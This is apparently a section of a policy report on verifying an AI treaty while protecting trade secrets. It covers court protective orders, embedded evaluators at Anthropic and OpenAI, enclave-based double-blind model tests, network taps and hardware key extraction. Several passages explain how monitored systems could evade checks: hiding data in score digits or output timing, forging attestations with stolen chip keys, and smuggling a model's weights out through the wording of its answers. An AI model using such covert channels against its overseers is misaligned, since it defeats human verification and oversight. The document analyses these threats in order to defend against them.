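Lawsuits are a closer match to treaty inspections, because the two sides don't want to cooperate. A company that accuses a competitor of copying its software has to read the competitor's code to prove it. The judge issues a protective order, which sets out who may see secret evidence, where they may see it, and the penalties for misusing it. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and most of Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for patent and trade secret cases.

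Under the model order, the owner puts the code on a computer in a secured room, normally at its lawyers' office. The computer has no connection to the internet or to any other machine. The other side's reviewers may read and search the code but may not copy it to any device. The owner may watch them only to make sure that nobody records or transmits the code. Reviewers can request paper copies of limited portions for court filings or testimony, but they can't print code simply to read it elsewhere. They must also keep the paper locked up and record the name of everyone who has inspected the code.

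Litigants often add page limits, such as no more than 25 consecutive pages. A limit like this stops reviewers from taking the whole program, but it would do little to protect a training recipe. The fictional developer's recipe is about 8,000 words, which fits on 16 pages at 500 words a page.

The model order also limits who can be a reviewer. A side that wants to use an outside expert must send the owner the expert's CV, the name of the expert's current employer, and a list of everyone who paid for the expert's work in the field during the past five years. The owner then has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches the judge, the owner must show that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need for that expert.

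The order's definition of an expert excludes past and current employees of either side or of a competitor. This rule would be harsh for AI, where most people who can read training code learned to do it at a developer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, once worked at OpenAI. The definition would bar Barnes from inspecting OpenAI or any of its competitors.

People who read the most sensitive technical material in a case also agree not to help anyone obtain patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), a federal appeals court reasoned that people find it very hard to suppress what they have learned, even if they honestly try. The restriction is narrow enough that readers can still work as engineers in the same field. AI developers keep their best methods out of patents, so an equivalent restriction would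 have to cover research and engineering, which is the whole profession of most readers.

Judges do punish breaches of protective orders. In Apple's patent suit against Samsung, Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, gave its client an expert report in which a junior lawyer had left some terms of Apple's licence with Nokia visible, and the report spread among Samsung's staff. According to Nokia, a Samsung executive later recited the terms during a licence negotiation. In 2014 the judge found that the firm had been careless but not dishonest, and made it pay Apple's and Nokia's legal costs over the leak, about $2 million. The payment may have made other law firms more careful, but the executive still knew the terms.

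### Training data in the OpenAI cases

Since 2023, authors and newspapers have sued OpenAI for training on their work without permission. To prove that OpenAI had used their work, they had to search the training data, which OpenAI treats as secret.

In September 2024, the two sides in the authors' case against OpenAI in California agreed on a procedure that closely followed the model order. OpenAI put the data on an offline computer in a secure room at its San Francisco office. Reviewers signed a confidentiality agreement and a visitors' log, showed identification and left their phones and laptops outside. They took notes on a computer that OpenAI supplied.

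The newspapers' case in New York went less smoothly. OpenAI gave the plaintiffs two virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware), and their lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching the data on them. On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the search programs and results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, so the plaintiffs could no longer use the recovered material to show where OpenAI had used their articles. *The New York Times* told the court that its team had to redo about a week's work, but that it had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the plaintiffs had requested, and denied that any files were lost.

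The loss was probably an accident, but it was hard to tell because OpenAI controlled both the evidence and the workspace in which its opponents examined it. A treaty inspector who lost results in the same way would have to explain the loss to a suspicious rival government, which would not be satisfied with "probably an accident". The inspectors could avoid this by copying their work every evening to an encrypted drive and locking it in the two-key safe on the site. This would protect their results without letting the developer's data leave the building.

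In 2022, before the lawsuits began, OpenAI deleted two collections of books that it had used to train GPT-3. It said it had stopped using them. The authors suing OpenAI could not inspect the deleted data, so they asked for the company's internal messages about the deletion, and in November 2025 a judge ordered it to hand over many of them. The dispute exposed lawyers' and employees' private discussions, which the company presumably valued more than an old dataset. A treaty should require developers to keep the relevant data from the day a declared run starts. This would help inspectors and spare honest developers similar disputes over deleted data.

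### Embedded evaluators in 2026

Outsiders gained much more access to AI companies in 2026, under terms they negotiated privately with the companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised independent evaluators permanent access equal to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also pledged employee-level access, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". People who work inside a developer on such terms are called embedded evaluators.

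The pledges left almost everything else undecided. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. A few days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI's own principles for assessors, which include time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

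Reuters reported on 13 October that both companies, despite promising to give up some control, had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. The proposals included banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once and having company employees observe them. Both companies insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

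Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms until those firms were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

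These replies concede that both companies keep some power to remove material, at least from some evaluators' reports, so "without editorial control" can only mean that the companies don't control the conclusions. Anthropic announced roughly this arrangement two days later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see such material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

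Six METR employees moved into Anthropic with "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic supplied their workspace and equipment and kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR published an assessment in November that shows how redaction can affect a report. It had begun work in August, before the October announcement, to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over 11 weeks, its team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing. The team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building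 AI*).

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. According to the assessment, METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

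The main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks. Because the range is so wide, the missing evidence matters, and a sceptical reader has to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a judgment that a company with full editorial control would have been tempted to cut.

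OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, among other matters. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out its contract in unusual detail in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

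- OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing, devices and desks.
- Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions. Transluce can disclose whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions.
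- Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish the results.

The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access that executives have not resolved. Appeals therefore stay inside the organisation. That may be tolerable in a voluntary pilot, but a treaty inspector would need someone outside the company to appeal to.

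Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which forbid OpenAI to request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings. In a treaty inspection, it would also let a cheating company suppress a lone engineer's admission of the cheating, so negotiators shouldn't copy it.

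Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but considers it well short of Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers say much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users.

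For a treaty, the most valuable term in these contracts is the evaluator's right to say what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. It exposes very few of the company's trade secrets, and without it readers could not tell whether a report's main evidence had been removed or had never existed.

How evaluators are paid is a separate weakness. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it for money, yet it pays Accenture directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of its coding tool, Claude Code. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. An inspecting body funded by a levy on all developers could at least solve the payment problem.

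### Bankers under similar rules

Anthropic applied some of the same ideas to the banks that handled its share listing in November 2026. According to Reuters reporting summarised in *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), the company told some of its 22 underwriters to assign only four senior bankers each, probably for fear of leaks. It also asked some senior bank officers to sign papers barring their core deal staff from working with rivals, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, for six months after the listing. Most banks had to read documents on a platform that records who opened which page, marks every copy with the reader's name and blocks saving.

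The rules met resistance even though the banks were earning more than $500 million in fees. Bankers and lawyers called such broad exclusivity rare. One banker refused to sign, saying few of the staff could promise to stay away from Anthropic's peers. The banks also found a way around the four-person limit. Treaty inspectors would face similar restrictions while earning civil servants' salaries.

Tracking documents would suit an inspection because it makes photographs and forwarded files traceable. But the bankers mostly had to protect figures that would become public within weeks, while the fictional developer wants to protect a method for a year or more from people who might remember it without ever writing it down.

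### British staff reading Huawei's code

The nearest precedent for a state checking a foreign company's secrets year after year is a centre that the Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened in Banbury, England, in 2010. Britain used it to look for security flaws in the equipment Huawei was selling to British phone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but they had to hold Britain's highest level of security clearance. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had a leading role in choosing the senior staff. From 2014 an oversight board under a British official supervised the work and published annual reports.

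The reports were often damning. In 2018 the board said it could offer only limited assurance, partly because staff could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in the equipment. The next year it reported that one product contained 70 full copies of the same encryption library, in four different versions. This finding embarrassed Huawei and gave network operators important information about its engineering, but it revealed nothing that a competitor would want to copy.

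No public evidence links the centre to a leak of Huawei's code, but a government that had copied the code would be unlikely to disclose it. Huawei did have reason to worry about Western spying. In 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers and obtained source code.

The centre shows that cleared staff can criticise a foreign company in public for years without publishing its secrets, but it is weaker evidence that a company can trust them. Britain had no equipment maker of Huawei's size that stood to gain from the code, whereas the United States and China both have developers that would gain from each other's training methods. Security clearance establishes that inspectors are loyal to the state that granted it, and in a treaty inspection that loyalty is part of the risk.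 OpenAI would probably not open its code to staff vetted by China's security ministry, nor would DeepSeek open its code to staff vetted by the American equivalent.

### Applying these rules to treaty inspectors

All these arrangements depend on some power over the people who see the confidential material. A lawyer who breaks a protective order can lose a licence and pay a fine, and an expert who does so will find little further work. International inspectors may have immunity from national courts, so one who leaked a company's trade secrets might not be held accountable. In litigation, a judge can also settle disputes over access within days or weeks. For treaty inspections, members would need to appoint someone in advance to settle them, preferably someone not paid by the company or its government.

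Lawsuits end, while inspections recur, and each new team adds people who know the secret. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of eventually leaking it and works in a team of three. If the inspecting body replaces the team every seven years, six people will have read the developer's methods after 14 years, and the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 6%.

If it replaces the team every two years, 21 people will have read them and the chance rises to 19%. The 1% is invented, but the pattern holds for any small number, so companies should prefer inspectors who stay. Rival governments may prefer the opposite, since an inspector who spends seven years at the same site may become reluctant to accuse anyone there. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years of service, which would be a reasonable compromise here too.

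Inspectors may also share what they learned with their own governments after they return home. A Chinese engineer who spends several years with the inspecting body and then returns to Beijing will be subject to the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges citizens to support state intelligence work. An American who comes back from inspecting a Chinese laboratory can expect US officials to invite them to talk about it. Any cooling-off period therefore has to cover government AI programmes as well as private employers, although no outsider could easily check that a government was obeying it.

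Even a ban on former inspectors taking private work may be hard to enforce. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a lawful job. Treaty members could get around this by passing laws that forbid developers to hire former inspectors for a set period. These laws would bind companies, which are easier to find than individuals and have more to lose.

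AI capabilities change in cycles of roughly 6 to 24 months, so Anthropic's six-month period for bankers looks short for someone who has read training code. The two-year period in the California order would take up a large part of a young engineer's career. Twelve months would protect most but not all methods while they are newest.

Clean teams and protective orders can't make inspectors forget what they have read, so the inspecting body can only reduce what each one learns. For instance, one inspector might check the utilisation figure while another checks the code from the disputed hours. No single leak would then reveal the whole method, but no inspector would see enough to notice that two innocent-looking parts don't fit together.

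### Terms for the fictional case

The inspectors in the fictional case still want to know whether the code accounts for the chips' work during the disputed 200 hours and, if the treaty's limit is 2 × 10^26 operations, whether utilisation stayed below 46%. A clean team of three could examine the evidence and answer each question with "yes", "no" or "unresolved", so that only its members would learn that utilisation was 40%.

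| Term | Cost to independence | Cost to recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments approve a list of readers in advance. They may strike off names then, but not after the inspecting body announces a visit. | Each government may strike off the most demanding readers. | The list has to be long, and few people qualify. |
| Readers disclose five years of employers and clients, and sell any shares in AI companies. Past work for a developer rules them out only at that company. | Small, though some may still favour an old employer's side. | Former employees of developers may have to give up very valuable shares. |
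| Code stays on an offline computer at the site. The readers' results go into the two-key safe every evening. | The developer can slow the work by keeping short hours or supplying a bad computer. | Readers must travel and work in an unpleasant room. |
| Readers may print 10 pages of code, and the printouts stay on site. | They may be unable to prove a disputed point later. | Small. |
| A government escort may watch for copying, but may not listen to the readers or see their searches and notes. | The escort can still guess what interests them from the time they spend on it. | Some people will dislike working under observation. |
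| The developer may request redactions of trade secrets within 48 hours. It cannot change the answers, and the readers may say what is missing. A referee settles disputes. | Other states have to trust conclusions without the evidence. | Readers cannot publish research from their best material. |
| Readers serve one developer at a time, for up to seven years. | They may grow too friendly with the company. | They depend on one posting for their experience. |
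| For 12 months after leaving, they may not work for any AI developer or government AI programme. The inspecting body pays them a market salary meanwhile. | Readers may go easy on the inspecting body's mistakes to keep the payment. | High, even with pay, because a year away from the field dates their skills. |
| Every member state makes disclosure a crime, with an exception for reporting treaty violations to the inspecting body. | A nervous reader may stay silent about a real violation. | Some candidates will not risk prosecution in a foreign country. |

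The paid year would cost little compared with a large training run. Senior engineers earn between $500,000 and $3 million a year, so paying a team of three would cost $1.5 million to $9 million each time the team changes. The fictional training run used 120 million chip-hours, which would cost $240 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The payment is therefore between 0.6% and 4% of the cost of a single run. A levy on all developers could cover it without making any inspector dependent on the company they inspect.

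Qualified people are harder to find than money. If five developers each need three readers who may not serve anyone else, the inspecting body has to find 15, plus replacements for those in their one-year cooling-off period. Fifteen is a large share of the roughly 50 people who work on AI verification technology, not all of whom can read training code.

The inspecting body could draw on engineers from AI developers to read code, but most of them live in the United States or China, and each government would trust the other's citizens least. Both governments would more easily accept engineers from countries without a frontier developer. Fewer of these engineers have the right experience, so the body would probably have to train some itself, using code that a developer no longer minds showing.

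## Checking models and logs by machine so that no person sees them

Instead of a clean team, a machine could calculate the fictional developer's utilisation, report "below 46%" and then erase its memory. The developer would then have to worry about who built the machine and how much information someone could hide in its answer.

### A confidential test, step by step

Most proposals for testing a model in secret use confidential computing. A chip with this feature sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, and encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Whoever runs the building can switch the machine off but isn't supposed to be able to read the data in the enclave. The manufacturer also builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

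Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure for testing a company's model with an outsider's secret questions. Applied to the fictional developer, it would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the inspectors agree on the test program and on what it may output. Each side calculates the program's hash, the short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
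2. One side starts an enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. The chip computes hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them. The signed statement, called an attestation, includes a new random number from each side so that nobody can reuse an old one.
4. Both sides compare the attestation with the hashes they expected. If anything differs, they send nothing.
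5. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and uploads them. The inspectors do the same with their questions.
6. Both sides approve the run, and the enclave puts the questions to the model.
7. The enclave releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The inspectors never see the weights. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them.

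The code for running the model can be secret too, since it may contain the developer's methods for making the model fast. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of this code. A program would then confirm that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The inspectors could hide parts of their test in the same way.

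This prevents hidden code from opening a network connection, but the result can still leak secrets. Hidden code in the test could read a secret number and use ordinary arithmetic to write it into the last digit of the score. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the size of the result.

### Trials with real companies

In 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its lighter commercial models, in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial on 27 August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model on subjects including biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using unreleased questions from MLCommons, a group that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

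The AVERI test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for submitting and approving the code.

The trial is good evidence that a large company will put a valuable model into such a machine, but a treaty test would have to be stricter. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, so much more than a score left the enclave. Google also found it too difficult to run the model without some proprietary code that the approval method couldn't cover, and AVERI accepted this. Google owned the model and ran the building, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. That arrangement was safe for Google's secrets, but a rival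 government would be unlikely to accept it.

In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute risked no real secrets, because they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the joint session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The machine ran for only 71 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the test. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026.

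Protected hardware no longer slows a test much if it is set up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how fast a machine with eight B200 chips ran with protection on and off. With protection on, running a trained model was only about 1% to 3% slower with good settings, but 30% to 40% slower with poor ones. The paper did not test whether the protection could be broken.

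The size of the fictional developer's model is a bigger problem. The kind of H100 that Google used has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2 terabytes of weights would need at least 25 of them. B200 chips hold more, but the model would still need 11, which is more than fit in one eight-chip machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues list protected clusters of many machines as their next milestone.

### Linking the tested model to the one in use

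To compare the tested model with the one in use, inspectors need to know that the hash of the model in use comes from the file that the servers load. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes ensuring this by also running the public service in enclaves.

Under their design, the testing enclave publishes a signed statement with the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the test result. When the developer later loads a model into an enclave that serves customers, that enclave computes the hash of the weights again and does not start if it differs from the published one. Customers can receive a signed statement with each answer, linking the answer to the tested model. Outsiders learn only the 32-byte hash of the weights, which is about 60 billion times smaller than the fictional model.

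The design also covers compressed models. The developer loads the full model into an enclave, which compresses it and signs a statement listing the hashes of both models. Inspectors can then accept the smaller model as a version of the larger one without seeing either.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the auditing part with Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters, and 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. Most of the difference arose because their enclave, in Amazon's cloud, could use only general-purpose processors. Measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest that this difference largely disappears on newer hardware.

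Hashes protect long files much better than short ones. Suppose the developer publishes the hash of a log entry that contains only the number of chips a job used. The building has 100,000 chips, so a competitor could hash every number from 1 to 100,000 and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and revealing the random number only to the machine that checks the entry.

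### Limiting the size of the answer

If the hardware enforces a limit on output, the limit works even when the test program is malicious. A pass-or-fail answer carries one bit of information. The fictional model's weights come to 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and its 50-kilobyte recipe comes to 400,000 bits. A competitor who wants only the recipe's twenty most useful numbers, to three digits each, needs about 200 bits.

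The table gives the number of tests that a thief would need if the program could reach the secret and used its whole output to smuggle it out:

| Most that one test may output | All the weights | Full recipe | Twenty key numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail (1 bit) | 16 trillion | 400,000 | 200 |
| A score from 0 to 1,000 (about 10 bits) | 1.6 trillion | 40,000 | 20 |
| A page of results (2 kilobytes) | 1 billion | 25 | 1 |
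| The model's answers (1 megabyte) | 2 million | 1 | 1 |

With one test a day, the weights are safe under every limit in the table. Stealing the full recipe would take about 1,100 years through pass-or-fail answers, but under a month through a page of results each day. The twenty numbers could be leaked in 20 scores, and no limit that still allows a useful result protects them for long.

The recipe is therefore safest if it never enters the machine, and testing a finished model doesn't require it. The weights file still reveals some of the methods, such as how many layers the model has. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the test program run the model without free access to individual weights, which would help hide these details.

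The limit on output has to cover everything the inspectors can observe. A program that can finish after either 61 or 62 minutes can send one bit without writing anything. The machine should release every result at a fixed time and replace detailed error messages with a single word. The treaty should also limit the total output over a year, because a thief could otherwise collect a secret from many small tests.

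### Repeating parts of a training run

A test of the finished model can't show what the chips did during the disputed 200 hours. To check that, a trusted cluster would have to rerun random segments of the training. The company could then no longer keep its recipe out of the cluster, because the rerun requires the training code and data.

Baker and colleagues propose that each side guard such a cluster against the other. The inspecting side would supply, secure and operate the computers. The developer's side would control the surrounding room, watch the operators, search them when they leave and monitor the only outgoing line. It might also have to line the room with metal to block radio signals. The developer could keep the keys to its files and unlock only the chosen segments, so that the cluster never held the whole run.

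A repetition is most faithful when it uses the same type of chip as the original run, but the inspectors may suspect that the developer's country has tampered with that type. They could instead ask the developer to adapt its code to other chips, or simulate the original chips on hardware they trust. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that simulation would take about 10,000 times as much computing as the original. A half-hour segment of the fictional run used 25,000 chip-hours, so simulating it would take 250 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as the whole training run.

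A dishonest developer might also fabricate saved weights that pass the check even though the declared training never took place. Researchers have proposed extra tests to catch this, but Baker and colleagues don't know which would be sufficient. Computing infrastructure that both sides trust is "a tall order", according to Scher and Thiergart.

The developer could avoid most of the repetition by training in protected mode from the start. Its chips would sign a record of the code and data that produced the weights. Asad and Grunseid found that protection slowed training by 10% to 13% on their eight-chip machine. At that rate, the fictional run would lose computing worth $24 million to $31 million. The loss could be higher, because they did not measure traffic between machines.

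### Monitoring devices on the cables

Inspectors could place network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, between chips or between the servers that hold them. The taps would pick up pieces of the weights and training updates, as well as the small programs that tell the chips what to calculate. Few other monitoring devices would reveal as much about the developer's methods.

Baker and colleagues would vet the taps in much the same way as the sealed power meters, by using a common design and taking apart a random sample. The taps would have no internet connection. Their recordings would go to a machine that both sides had secured, which would output only whether the traffic matched the declaration. Nobody yet has a complete method for this comparison.

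Tapping the links between individual chips would require engineers to modify some of the fastest and most proprietary parts of a data centre. Links between servers are easier to reach, but a tap there would capture less information. A tap on a server link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would still fill a 1-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples.

Confidential computing encrypts the traffic between chips, so taps cannot read it unless the developer gives the analysing machine its keys or turns the protection off during normal work. Giving the keys only to a machine that the developer supervises seems better, since turning the protection off would expose the traffic to others besides the inspectors.

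In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by monitoring only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their device hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the developer keeps the original data. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random picks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

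The developer doesn't have to trust the inspectors' part of the device. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the developer a copy of every hash, which it can compare with its own calculation. Another component, which the developer controls, sends the hashes at fixed times so their timing can't carry a message. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to one before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

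Checking models and logs by machine is a promising way to protect secrets, but it catches only some kinds of cheating. A developer could still secretly train a model inside the building and try to smuggle it out in the wording of its public model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre with 200,000 busy chips could hide 40 megabits per second this way, enough to move a 1-terabyte model out in under three days. That is a worst case, and making the public model's answers exactly repeatable would lower the rate.

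So far the device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a small team of engineers for a few months, and they expect the parts to be fairly cheap.

The proposals expose different secrets and divide control differently:

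| Method | What enters | Who builds and runs it | Who holds the keys | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential test | Weights, code for running the model, test questions | Chip makers build it; a cloud provider or one of the parties runs it | The chip holds the memory and signing keys; each side encrypts its own files | A score, or answers if the parties allow it |
| Repeated training segments | Training code, data samples, saved weights | The inspecting side supplies and operates it; the developer's side guards the room | The developer, if it unlocks each segment separately | Match or no match |
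| Taps between chips or servers | Samples of weights, training updates and chip programs | Both sides approve the design and examine samples | The developer, which must share link keys with the analysing machine | Match or no match |
| Device on outside cables | All traffic into and out of the building | Each side supplies the parts it relies on | The developer | Hashes, then match or no match for selected data |

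### If a state breaks the hardware

A confidential test's protection depends entirely on the chip's secret keys. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted such keys from current server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They placed a small device between a memory module and its socket and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same code, so they could gradually work out what the codes meant.

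A thief with a stolen signing key can make an ordinary computer produce the attestation of a protected one. The fictional developer would check the attestation, find it correct and send its weights to a machine that copies them. The output limit wouldn't help, because the fake machine wouldn't be running the software that enforces it.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a lasting repair requires changes to the processor itself. The paper also points out that these physical attacks are harder in well-guarded data centres, because the attacker has to open the machine. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protection does not cover such attacks. That may be reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, who can usually trust the guards, but in a treaty inspection the guards may work for the government that wants the secret.

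Who is at risk therefore depends on where the machine is. In the developer's building, the weights are about as safe as they were before the test, but the developer could read the questions or forge the result. At the inspecting body's headquarters, the questions are safe but the weights are exposed. Keeping the machine in a room that neither side can enter alone would protect both sides much better than relying on the chip to be secure.

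The chip's maker is another risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues regard an enclave as safe unless the cloud provider and the manufacturer work together against the user. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese developer would have to consider whether the US government could get them to work with the cloud provider in this way. An American developer would have the same concern about a Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre.

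Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. This makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely, because every machine receives the weights and a thief needs to break into only one. For a valuable model, using a single machine under joint guard seems wiser.

States could also pay for better chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion, but confidential tests need only a few machines, so purpose-built hardware would be affordable. Both sides would still have to make sure that its designer hadn't added a back door.

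### When the two sides dispute a score

Even a machine that runs a test correctly can give an inconclusive result. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model three times on a general-knowledge test, once in the enclave and twice outside it. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and the scores varied because the model chose its words partly at random. With a pass mark of 50%, it would have passed twice and failed once. The uncompressed model scored 58.9%.

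A treaty could reduce such disputes by fixing the random choices in advance, specifying which version of the model to test, and requiring a repeat test whenever the score is close to the pass mark. These repeats would have to count towards the yearly output limit.

If the developer still disputed a failure, it would want to see the questions, but the inspectors would want to keep them secret for the next test. The signed hashes would show that neither side had changed the model or the questions since the first run. A clean team could read the disputed questions and the model's answers, and decide whether the program had graded them correctly. If the team had to show the developer 20 of the 500 questions, the inspectors would need to replace only 4% of their test.

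## Protecting other customers when a cloud data centre is inspected

A trusted machine can test the fictional developer's model without exposing it, but the other 50,000 chips in the building serve other customers. Inspectors can't ignore those customers, because one of them might be the developer under another name.

### What an inspector could learn about the neighbours

Large cloud customers usually rent whole machines. Smaller ones may share a machine, or even a single chip divided into parts. Software keeps customers out of one another's files, but they still share cables and power supplies, and the provider stores its records on all of them in the same systems.

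An inspector who opens a log to check one customer may also see data about other customers. Customers' names can be sensitive, since a carmaker's rivals would like to know that it has rented thousands of chips. The size and timing of jobs show when a project began and how fast it is growing, and network records show who exchanges data with whom. Stored files would reveal the most, but inspectors rarely need to open them.

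*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the information that cloud providers already collect. This includes customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, the hardware and hours each customer used, and the power use and network traffic of groups of machines. Some providers also record how busy each chip is. Providers don't normally collect customers' code, data or training settings, and they design their systems so that they can't read this material. A treaty could limit inspectors to the kinds of records that providers already keep. Customers can fake their identity but would struggle to fake their billed hours, because the provider measures those itself.

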